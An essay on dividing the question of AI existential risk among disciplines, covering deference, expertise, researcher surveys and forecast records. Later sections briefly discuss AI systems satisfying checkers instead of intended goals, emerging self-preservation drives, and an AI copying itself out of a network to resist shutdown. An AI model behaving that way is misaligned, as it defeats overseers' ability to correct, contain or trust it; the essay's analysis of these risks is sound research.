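# Dividing the question of AI risk among established disciplines

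## The claim that AI risk has no experts, and the reply

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who know AI well give wildly different estimates of how likely that is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, opens with the two extremes. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, considers it effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that award with LeCun, personally puts it above 50%, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

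A common view is that nobody is an expert on AI risk because no discipline studies it, so people without a settled view must weigh the arguments for themselves. The reply is that the question has parts, and some people are experts on those parts. Machine learning researchers know a good deal about how AI systems learn, and economists know a good deal about how new technology affects growth. Someone who can't judge the whole question could rely on the relevant experts for each part and then combine their answers.

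### Credence, deference and conditional probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is possible but unlikely might have a credence of 0.3 in it. To defer is to adopt someone else's credence because they are better placed to judge, whatever one's own view of the arguments. For example, someone who sees a clear sky and feels sure it will stay dry might still adopt the forecaster's credence of 0.3 in rain. A conditional probability, written P(B given A), is the probability of B if A is true. A cricket match might have a 20% chance of being cancelled overall and a 60% chance if it rains.

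Most statements about AI risk have a conditional probability inside them. Let T stand for the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Let C stand for an existential catastrophe from AI. Then

P(C) = P(T) × P(C given T) + P(not T) × P(C given not T)

If AI that is not transformative could not cause such a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is P(T), the probability of transformative AI, multiplied by P(C given T). Two people can agree about the pace of technology, both putting P(T) at 0.5, and still end up at 1% and 30% because one puts P(C given T) at 0.02 and the other at 0.6.

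In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, Aryeh Englander, whose doctoral research is on whether anyone can quantify these risks, gave two estimates of his own. He put the probability that AI will match or beat humans at things like strategic planning, scientific research and social manipulation within 10 to 40 years somewhere between 5% and 95%. If such AI arrives, he put the probability of permanent catastrophic harm between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the two low ends gives 0.005%, or one in 20,000, and multiplying the two high ends gives about 90%. His uncertainty alone covers most of the distance between LeCun's estimate and Yampolskiy's.

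### Epistemic modesty and its critics

Englander's range is so wide partly because he takes epistemic modesty seriously. He describes it roughly as looking at what the experts say. Many people at least as clever as he is have thought about AI for longer, and they disagree with him and with one another. His own opinion also shifts with whatever he read last, and he sees little reason to trust it.

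According to the strong form of modesty, a person's final credence should be whatever the credences of the relevant experts imply, and they should give their own impression of the arguments no extra weight because it is theirs. The argument for this is mostly from symmetry. Suppose two equally well-informed colleagues put 0.7 and 0.3 on the same claim. An outsider who knew only that would say 0.5, and neither colleague has grounds for thinking their own judgment is more reliable. If only one of the two is a specialist, the sensible compromise is much closer to the specialist's credence.

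Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, wrote *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) largely against this way of thinking. He doesn't advise people to trust themselves over experts as a general rule. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he defers completely to the stock market on the short-term relative prices of heavily traded shares. Firms pay very able people to find errors in those prices, these people quickly learn whether they were right, and anyone who finds an error makes money by correcting it.

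Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan was a different case. He had concluded from reading economists' blogs that the bank was creating too little money, and a friend asked how someone outside the field could claim to know that. Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the system would correct such a mistake. A single committee controlled the money supply, its members earned no bonus when the economy grew, and an outsider who saw the error could not profit by fixing it. The bank soon changed course under new leadership, and real growth of 2.3% followed. Yudkowsky himself calls the example cherry-picked. It is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because the new policy may not have caused the growth, and because Nobel laureates had already made the same criticism, so he was choosing between experts more than overruling them.

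Yudkowsky's test is more useful here than his example. He decides how far to defer to a group by looking at how its members come to hold their views and what happens when they are wrong. Someone who applied that test topic by topic could defer to neuroscientists about brains but to nobody about the year 2100. A believer in modesty and a follower of Yudkowsky could agree on many particular cases.

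Both of them need a group to defer to, or to overrule. A simple version of modesty fits in one line:

final credence = w × (the experts' credence) + (1 − w) × (one's own credence)

with w close to 1 when the experts really are much better placed. Before anyone can use the formula, somebody has to say who the experts are and how much better they are. For catastrophe from AI, people can't agree even on who they are.

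Englander points out that AI safety researchers, who seem the obvious experts, selected themselves by worrying about the topic, and that working on it may have biased them since. AI researchers in general are a larger and more varied group. Yampolskiy, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), calls them the "wrong experts" because a software developer is not necessarily a security expert. This argument favours his own side, since most of the prominent sceptics he has in mind are AI researchers. Luke Muehlhauser had the same difficulty in *Is my view contrarian?* when he tried to work out whether his pessimism about advanced AI was unusual. A survey of the hundred most-cited authors in AI suggested that it was, but his impression was that such people know current methods, especially in their own subfield, and have seldom thought much about long-term effects. He considered asking "AGI impact experts"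 instead (AGI is AI with general abilities on a par with a human's), but found no standard credential that would identify them.

Choosing which group counts as the experts therefore nearly determines the answer. The modest response is still to be very unsure, as Englander is. A credence somewhere between one in 20,000 and nine in ten is honest, but a government could use it to justify almost any budget for the problem.

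### "No field of experts"

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, plainly stated the no-experts claim in 2021. He had argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in human history, because transformative AI may well arrive during it. In *AI Timelines*, he agreed that no robust expert consensus supports this argument, and added that his claims concern topics that "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them". In his view, no job or credential makes a person an expert on when transformative AI will come. He thought AI researchers had some of the relevant knowledge, but he rejected relying on them alone because building a technology is a different activity from forecasting it. He compared doing so to asking solar energy companies, or oil companies, to forecast climate change.

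Writers who accept something like this premise draw different conclusions from it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* grants that a physician reads an MRI scan better than an eight-year-old does, but suggests giving their views on a coming apocalypse equal weight and judging arguments on their merits, whatever the credentials of the person making them. The If Anyone Builds It supplement takes disagreement among experts, rather than their absence, as a sign that the field is technically immature, and it also tells readers to assess the arguments for themselves. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecast by analogy needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to count frequencies in, and that the choice of class comes down to the analyst's intuition. If that is right, a lay reader who carefully weighs the arguments and arrives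 at 15% has not produced a number worth acting on either.

Karnofsky thought that waiting decades for a mature field would be reckless if the hypothesis were true. In his view, someone who has investigated the hypothesis as far as is reasonable, and found nothing wrong with it except the lack of consensus, should not dismiss it.

The step from "no field covers this" to "judge it yourself" is weak, because some disciplines may cover parts of the question even if none covers all of it. The physician may have no special insight into apocalypses in general. But if a particular story about the apocalypse depended on how a virus damages the lungs, she would be worth asking before the eight-year-old, and her answer might be enough to refute the story.

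Karnofsky himself provided the material for this objection. Shortly after his remark about the missing field, he listed the questions behind his forecast, with the relevant disciplines in brackets after each.

| Sub-question, in shortened form | Disciplines Karnofsky names |
|---|---|
| Are AI capabilities getting more impressive over time? | AI, history of AI |
| How do AI models compare with animal and human brains? | AI, neuroscience |
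| How do AI capabilities compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behaviour) |
| What would it cost to train a large AI system for a difficult task? | AI, curve-fitting |
| What should one expect knowing only the years, researchers and money spent on AI so far? | Philosophy, probability |
| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
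| What has hype about AI been like in the past? | History |

A sub-question here is a question whose answer is one input to the question of AI risk. All seven qualify, but they all bear on P(T), that is, on whether and when transformative AI will arrive. None concerns whether such a system would pursue aims its makers did not intend, or whether people could stop it if it did. This is not a fault in Karnofsky's essay, which was about timing, but someone who wants to estimate P(C) has to find the other sub-questions elsewhere.

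Several of the rows are also more like different ways of measuring the same thing than parts of one machine, and the measurements disagree. In Karnofsky's summary, a survey of AI researchers implied roughly a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2100. An estimate based on the cost of training a model as large as a human brain gave about 80%, and one based only on years, researchers and money gave 20%. His overall figure was about two-thirds. Specialists had reviewed most of the reports he drew on, but he weighed them against one another himself.

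### The reply in four steps

Englander nearly states the reply himself. After failing to find the real experts on the whole question, he wonders whether people could make more progress by dividing the high-level questions into smaller arguments. He immediately worries that this might leave everyone more confused, because whoever divides the questions may have misunderstood the smaller arguments. This worry is serious. An economist asked whether AI will speed up growth may give an estimate with something like the spread of personal computers in mind. If the person asking meant machines that can do every job, the economist has given a good answer to a different question, and no one could detect the mix-up from the number alone.

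He nonetheless uses sub-questions in practice. When he reads AI risk sceptics closely, many of them seem to him to concede much of what the other side claims on particular points, and he treats each concession as fairly strong evidence on that point. These concessions are a large part of why the upper ends of his two ranges are so high. He also invites readers to show him that some group shouldn't count as expert on some set of sub-questions, which only makes sense if expertise can differ between parts of the problem.

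The reply has no canonical statement. Pieces of it turn up in discussions like these, usually as an aside. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. The question of how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is divides into sub-questions.
2. Each sub-question has an owner field, a discipline with the methods, the feedback and the practice of answering that sub-question as it is asked.
3. On each sub-question, people outside the owner field should defer to it.
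4. The answers together fix the overall probability, or at least narrow it.

This argument recommends piecewise deference, which means deferring on each sub-question to experts in the relevant field and then combining their answers. People already do this on other subjects. Someone thinking about climate policy may take estimates of warming from climate scientists, estimates of costs from economists, and perhaps some guidance from philosophers on how much to care about people not yet born.

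Step three applies modesty again, on a smaller scale. The dispute between the modest and Yudkowsky therefore applies here too, but it is easier to settle whether to trust neuroscientists about neurons than whether to trust anyone about the end of the world.

Step four has a strong version and a weak one, and even the weak one would be useful. How much it narrows the range depends heavily on which part of the question gets an answer. If experts in some field could tell Englander that the chance of human-level AI in his window is exactly 50%, his overall range would run from 0.05% to about 48%, and the top would still be 950 times the bottom. If they could tell him instead that the chance of catastrophe given such AI is exactly 10%, while the first number stayed as uncertain as before, the range would run from 0.5% to 9.5%, a factor of 19. Nearly all the disciplines Karnofsky lists in brackets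 would help with the first number. The calculation also assumes that the two answers don't affect each other, but they may well do so. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it, so a change in one answer should probably change the other. Experts on either side of that link may have no reason to study it.

The whole argument depends on step two. Karnofsky's table gives some support to the idea that recognised disciplines are relevant to the parts of the question, but the argument needs them to be able to answer those parts. Six of his seven rows name two disciplines rather than one, and "curve-fitting" is a technique that many disciplines use rather than a discipline itself.

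## What it takes for a field to own a question

When people say that a field "covers" a question, they may mean that it studies the topic, that it has methods for answering that exact question, that its members have often made such judgments and learned which were right, or that they agree on the answer. Some of these can be true of a field while others are not.

Suppose a school has to decide during an epidemic whether opening the classroom windows would do much good. The answer depends on how long droplets of breath stay in the air of a room and where a draught carries them. These are questions about fluid dynamics, and the people with methods for answering them are mostly engineers. Most people would ask a doctor, though, because the worry is a virus. Doctors know what the virus does to a body and how to treat it. But a doctor who treats a thousand infected patients gets plenty of feedback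 about treatment and seldom finds out which room a patient caught the virus in, let alone whether an open window would have helped. Even if every doctor in the country gave the same advice about windows, most of them would never have measured the air in a room.

The mistake is easy to make because medicine is close to the right field and has far more prestige. It's also hard to notice afterwards, because a headteacher who has humbly deferred to a doctor has little reason to wonder whether she asked the wrong expert.

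The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* quotes Andrew Critch, himself an AI researcher, as warning that expertise in AI or nuclear engineering doesn't make a person an expert in reasoning about human extinction.

In step two of the argument, a field that owns a question needs methods, feedback and practice, but its members don't need to agree. Economists disagree about how a higher minimum wage affects employment, but they are still the people to ask. An outsider who defers to a divided field gets a range instead of a single number.

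### How an outsider can check

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two self-described experts who contradict each other. In his strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and the skill to find true answers to new questions about it. In his weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and what prominent people in the field think of it, even if her own conclusions are wrong. AI risk has plenty of experts in the weak sense, but deference on a sub-question makes sense only if someone is an expert on it in the strong sense.

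According to Goldman, a layperson can use five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

Arguments help a layperson less than they seem to, because he usually can't tell whether the premises are true. He can still watch how a debate goes. If one speaker answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence about who knows more, though Goldman warns that a polished debater can give the same impression. Sometimes experts don't share their argument. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, complains about a widely reported estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy. The company cited a proprietary database and the experience of more than 100 experts, none of whom it named. Boyd worries that when real experts hide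 their reasoning, outsiders lose one of the few ways to tell them from impostors.

Counting heads can mislead as well. Suppose an expert, X, believes some hypothesis H. How far this should move a listener depends on a ratio:

P(X believes H given H) / P(X believes H given not H)

If X would believe H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 4, and a listener who started at 50% should move to 80%. When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the listener multiplies by another ratio:

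P(Y believes H given H, and X believes H) / P(Y believes H given not H, and X believes H)

If Y is as reliable as X and worked the matter out separately, the second ratio is also 4, the two ratios multiply to 16, and the listener's confidence should rise to 94%. If Y copies whatever X thinks, the second ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 80%, no matter how many other people also copy X. Goldman shows that Y's agreement also adds no evidence if Y adopts only 40% of X's opinions but is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones. So a thousand AI researchers who took their view of catastrophe from the same few books, or their dismissal of it from the same few supervisors, may add very little evidence beyond what those writers and supervisors thought.

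Credentials have a similar weakness, since they mostly show that the holder agrees with the awarding body about the things it tests. A doctorate in machine learning certifies that its holder can do machine learning research.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks a bias shared by a whole discipline is more serious than one person's financial interest, because the colleagues an outsider might consult for a second opinion have it too.

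That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence. A layperson who can't judge a field's current claims seems equally unable to judge its past ones, but Goldman answers that claims become easier to judge with time. Today only someone with special knowledge can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day people in Santa Fe will be able to see for themselves. When the same people are repeatedly right about such things, a layperson can infer that they know something he doesn't, and can extend some of that trust to the people they train. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic about assessing experts from the outside.

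The record of AI forecasts is thin, and people have misread it. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this finding to a mistake in how Armstrong and Sotala built and read a spreadsheet, and both agreed with her. The correction removes a reason to think that AI experts have no special knowledge of timing, but it doesn't show that they have any, because two groups can predict different dates and both be wrong.

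### Regularity and feedback

Daniel Kahneman studied how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions are often superb. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they mostly agreed. They concluded that the environment has to be regular enough to contain real clues about what will happen, and that the person has to have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many burning buildings. A professional stock picker gets feedback every day but can learn little from it, because any public clue to a share's future price should already have changed the price.

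Their conditions help distinguish a weather forecast from a forecast of AI in twenty years. Eclipses can be predicted far in advance, so distance in time doesn't by itself make a question hard.

| Question | Fields that study the topic | Method for this exact question | Feedback on such forecasts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain here tomorrow? | Meteorology | Yes | A result every day | Usually |
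| Will there be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130? | Astronomy | Yes | Centuries of earlier eclipses | Yes |
| Will AI be able to do nearly all human work in twenty years? | AI research, economics, neuroscience and others | Several, with conflicting results | Very little at that range | No |

Daily forecasts can be tested much faster than twenty-year forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70% every day, a rival puts it at 50%, and it rains on 70% of days. After about 36 independent days, the results will typically favour the first forecaster by roughly 20 to 1. Someone who made twenty-year forecasts one after another would need 720 years to get as many results. People can make many twenty-year forecasts at once, but forecasts about AI tend to come true or fail together, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent forecasts.

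Researchers can get feedback sooner by making short-term forecasts, such as how AI systems will score on tests next year. It is uncertain whether skill at these forecasts carries over to twenty-year ones, because expertise often covers less than it seems to. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Weather forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail. Auditors who are good at checking what customers owe a company may be much worse at spotting fraud. The danger is greatest when people get good feedback on short-term tasks, because it builds confidence they then take into long-term ones, where the feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. An AI researcher may learn within a week whether a training method works, and this could make her very good at judging training methods without making her any better at forecasting AI twenty years ahead.

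Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. Forecasts of AI could similarly change the outcomes used to judge them. A prediction that AI is close may attract the money that brings it closer, and a warning that people heed will look like a false alarm.

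Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasts found that highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting political events far ahead. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the experts weren't at fault, because the task is impossible. This goes further than the evidence. Tetlock's result shows that political expertise didn't help, but both groups could still have had some ability to predict events. A forecast of AI is also only partly about politics. The cost of computing has followed a fairly steady trend for decades, while a government's decision to ban or subsidise a technology might depend on one election. Some parts of the question may be much more predictable than the whole, which is a reason to divide it.

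Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but a field can also answer a question by calculation, as astronomers do. Before trusting a formula over a person, they want confidence that it includes the right variables, a clear measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. A bank that predicts which loans will default can meet all of these requirements, but no one can fit a formula for the arrival of transformative AI to earlier arrivals, because there have been none.

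### Hybridised questions

A field with good methods and good feedback may still have only some of what a question needs. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls a question hybridised when answering it reliably takes evidence from two or more fields, skills from two or more fields, or both. His example is the question of what caused the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, which calls for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. An expert trespasses when she judges such a question confidently with only her own field's resources. Linus Pauling, for example, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, and accused the medical establishment of fraud when its trials found otherwise.

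According to Ballantyne, clever people do this partly because skills transfer poorly. In one experiment he describes, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But the new task was almost identical to the old one. In another study, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure. People also sometimes apply a skill where they shouldn't. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing you did in problems like this.

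The expert also has trouble noticing her mistake, because she lacks the knowledge she would need to see it. An economist who thinks of personal computers when asked about AI may be making the schoolboy's error, and so may a computer scientist who treats a government as a program with a bug in it.

Ballantyne allows some trespassing. An expert may ignore another field if she has good reason to think it has nothing relevant to offer, as most people think of astrology. She may also answer a question from that field if her own evidence settles it, or if her skills carry over and she has the other field's evidence. He thinks trespassers can seldom show that they meet any of these conditions, and that they should usually learn the other field or be less confident. More practically, he suggests working with colleagues from the other field. If they test her answer and find it sound, she has better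 grounds for it, though she still needs some way of knowing that they represent their field well.

Others think Ballantyne is too strict. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that they also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, objects that Ballantyne never shows that trespassing is bad for society on balance. Smith may be right. Outsiders do sometimes find mistakes that insiders have missed, and a discipline that could shut them out would escape criticism it deserved. But society can benefit from hearing a hundred trespassers even if ninety-five of them are wrong, while a reader who wants to adopt one trespasser's credence has to worry that it belongs to one of the ninety-five.

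### Whether division removes the problem

One way to avoid trespassing is to retreat to a narrower question that belongs to a single field. This is close to the first two steps of the argument for piecewise deference, and Ballantyne tests it on free will. Metaphysicians who learn that neuroscientists and psychologists also study free will might stop saying whether humans are free and say only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. This narrower question is also hybridised, though it looks like pure metaphysics. Some philosophers now run experiments on people's intuitions about it, and it also depends on what a law of nature is, which is a matter for philosophers of science.

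The same thing happens with AI. To answer whether people could shut down an AI system that tried to prevent them, we need machine learning researchers to say what the system can do, security specialists to say how it might copy itself elsewhere, and somebody who understands organisations to say whether a company would notice in time and be willing to lose the revenue. If the security specialists were asked only whether the system could copy itself out of the company's network, they would need to know how good it was at finding flaws in software, which is partly a question for machine learning researchers. Dividing further eventually produces questions that one field can answer alone, such as how much data could leave a particular network in a day without setting off an alarm. But those questions are very small, and judging whether together they amount to the original question takes the same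 mix of expertise as the original did.

Dividing the question therefore solves only part of the problem and moves much of it elsewhere. It is still worth doing, because a mistake about how much data can leave a network is easier to catch than a mistake about the fate of humanity.

Ballantyne notes in a footnote that an expert can also make a conditional claim: if the other field shows that p is true, then q follows. He counts such a claim as part of the expert's own field because she doesn't have to say whether p is true. For example, a security specialist can suppose that an AI system is as good at finding flaws as the best human hackers, and say what would follow for a given network. But the supposition must be precise enough for her methods to apply, and supposing only that the system is "superintelligent" gives her almost nothing to calculate with.

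### Election models and climate science

Karnofsky has a more general reason to doubt that academic disciplines own the questions that matter here. He isn't sure that forecasting transformative AI is the kind of work that suits an academic field. He thinks it is more like building a model to predict who will win an election than like political science, which studies how governments and the people they govern interact. He also compares it to trading in financial markets, which involves predicting whether a price will rise, rather than to economics, which might study why recessions happen. A political scientist may understand voters very well without ever having estimated a candidate's chance of winning. If Karnofsky is right, a discipline could study transformative AI for a century and still lack the practice in forecasting that owning the question requires.

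The comparison with election models is generous to AI forecasting in one respect, because election modellers get better feedback. They can test a method on many past elections, with polls for each, and they get new results every few years. This is the feedback that Kahneman and Klein look for, even if universities don't always reward modellers for using it.

Karnofsky compared AI researchers with solar and oil companies to make a point about skill. The comparison also implies a conflict of interest, though he doesn't say so, because both kinds of company would profit from particular answers. A university researcher with no shares in an AI company mostly avoids that conflict but may still have no practice at forecasting.

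Climate science is an academic field that makes forecasts, and Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that it invests a lot in them. So the need for a forecast can't be enough to keep a question out of universities. Climate scientists can forecast decades ahead because they have physical laws that will still hold in 2100 and long records to check their models against.

Climate scientists leave a large part of the forecast to other people. A climate model takes a path of future emissions as its input, and that path depends on economies, technologies and governments. Climate scientists know most about how likely different amounts of warming are for a given path, and they can estimate this without knowing how much oil people will burn in 2070. The nearest equivalents for AI are conditional questions whose answers depend on something stable or can be tested. Security specialists have no special knowledge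 of whether a dangerous AI system will exist in twenty years. But if someone specifies what the system can do and which network it runs on, security specialists may be able to say whether it could escape, and they can test this on a copy of the network.

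## What machine learning and computer security can answer

An outsider who wants to defer to experts on AI risk will probably start with machine learning researchers and computer security specialists, because both work directly with AI systems. People assume that machine learning researchers know how capable the systems will become, how soon, and whether training gives the systems the goals their makers intended. They assume that security specialists know whether people could contain a capable system and whether its developer could prevent its theft.

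### When machines could do all human work

Much of what outsiders know about machine learning researchers' expectations comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the project's 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading conferences and journals. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance that by 2116 machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Separate random groups answered the two questions, and both were asked what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

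An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. For any year t, therefore,

P(all occupations by t) ≥ P(all tasks by t)

and the date for occupations ought to be no later than the date for tasks. It is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and say they don't know the reason. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would carry on without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have brought awkward details to mind. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task.

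Ordinary disagreement between experts can't explain the gap. The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had about the same knowledge and mix of opinions. An astronomer gives the same date for an eclipse whether asked when the Moon will cover the Sun or when the Sun will disappear behind the Moon.

The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Respondents who named the year in which the chance of machines being able to do every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who instead gave the chance for particular years implied 34 years.

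The essayist Scott Alexander suggests in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many respondents made up an opinion on the spot. They had invented a new vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars, and might never have thought about the question in these terms. He compares them to the respondents in a 2010 poll, who were more willing to let "gays" than "homosexuals" serve in the military.

If he is right, the researchers aren't the authorities on this question, because most of them have never turned what they know about AI into a forecast. Anyone who defers to them also has to choose which wording of the survey question to rely on. A reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the answers to the two questions and puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. If such machines had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance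 that they arrive by the late 2040s and cause one would be about 5% using only the question about tasks, and about 2% using the pooled answers.

The gap has appeared in every round.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of all tasks by | 50% chance of all occupations by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
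| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press. The low response rate matters less if the people who reply resemble those who don't. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked this for the 2023 round in the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. A more serious problem is that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Those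 researchers are also the most likely to have used models that nobody outside their companies has seen.

### The forecasts beside measured progress

The surveys also cover narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. In early 2023, Alexander graded the 2016 answers. Respondents had dated six milestones too early and six too late, and had correctly predicted that AI would be able to write high school history essays in 2023.

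The 2022 answers to the same questions were far less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the respondents' median date, none arrived later, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% range. In 2019 a poker program had beaten players including a World Series of Poker champion, but the 2022 respondents expected this kind of success in 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed, and the judges thought it met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

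Alexander suspects that people give whatever number of years sounds reasonable, perhaps a few for an easy task and fifty for a very hard one. If they gave similar numbers in 2016 and 2022, the 2016 group would look prescient and the 2022 group foolish, even if neither knew much. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to be reached and the order in which they were reached. If the respondents had merely been too cautious, they would have got the order right despite getting the dates wrong. But this is a small test, because most of the milestones had not yet been reached.

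The 2023 respondents seem to have underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics as well. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, or by 2045, and a 50% chance of being able to solve long-standing open problems within 27 years. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the unchecked ones may contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to judge how much of the work is important, but 2045 already looks very late for the journal-theorem forecast.

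Forecasts of AI progress over a single year have been both too low and too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a contest in which 413 people predicted AI benchmarks and other measures for 2025. Scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose faster than the group expected. Jonas Vollmer, who finished tenth, overestimated progress on a benchmark of software repairs, and two other forecasters who did well overestimated progress on a benchmark of AI research.

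Another measure is the length of task a system can handle. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the best figure was 1.5 hours when its survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave the same chance by 2028. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. It puts that model at 16 hours or more at the easier standard of 50% success, and warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026).

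Machine learning researchers can therefore say a good deal about what systems do now, something about next year, and much less about 2045. This is partly because progress over that long a period depends on things outside their field, such as investment and the supply of chips. It also depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found that half its respondents thought it unlikely that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. Grace and colleagues describe these respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

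### Whether training gives a system the intended goals

Developers train a modern AI system by giving it many tasks, scoring what it does, and adjusting the numbers inside it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They don't write a goal into it, and different aims can produce the same score. A system that learns to write good code will pass the developer's checks, and so will a system that learns to satisfy whatever does the checking. As long as the checks are sound, the developer can't use the scores to tell the two systems apart.

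Whether an AI system does the task its designers intended or only what passes their checks is a question for machine learning, if it belongs to any field. Researchers can build a test with a faulty check, see whether the system exploits the fault, and change the training. But the case that matters for existential risk is a system with a real chance of taking control, and nobody can safely run that test. A harmless imitation helps only if the system can't tell it from a real chance.

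The researchers are divided. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 46% thought that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information. Severin Field asked more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students answered. Of these, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own.

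Field found that answers clustered. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent thought the opposite and wanted developers to slow down. The first group also knew less about AI safety research, and the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with its concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the prediction that systems with very different final goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. (The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the 63%.) Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its concepts.

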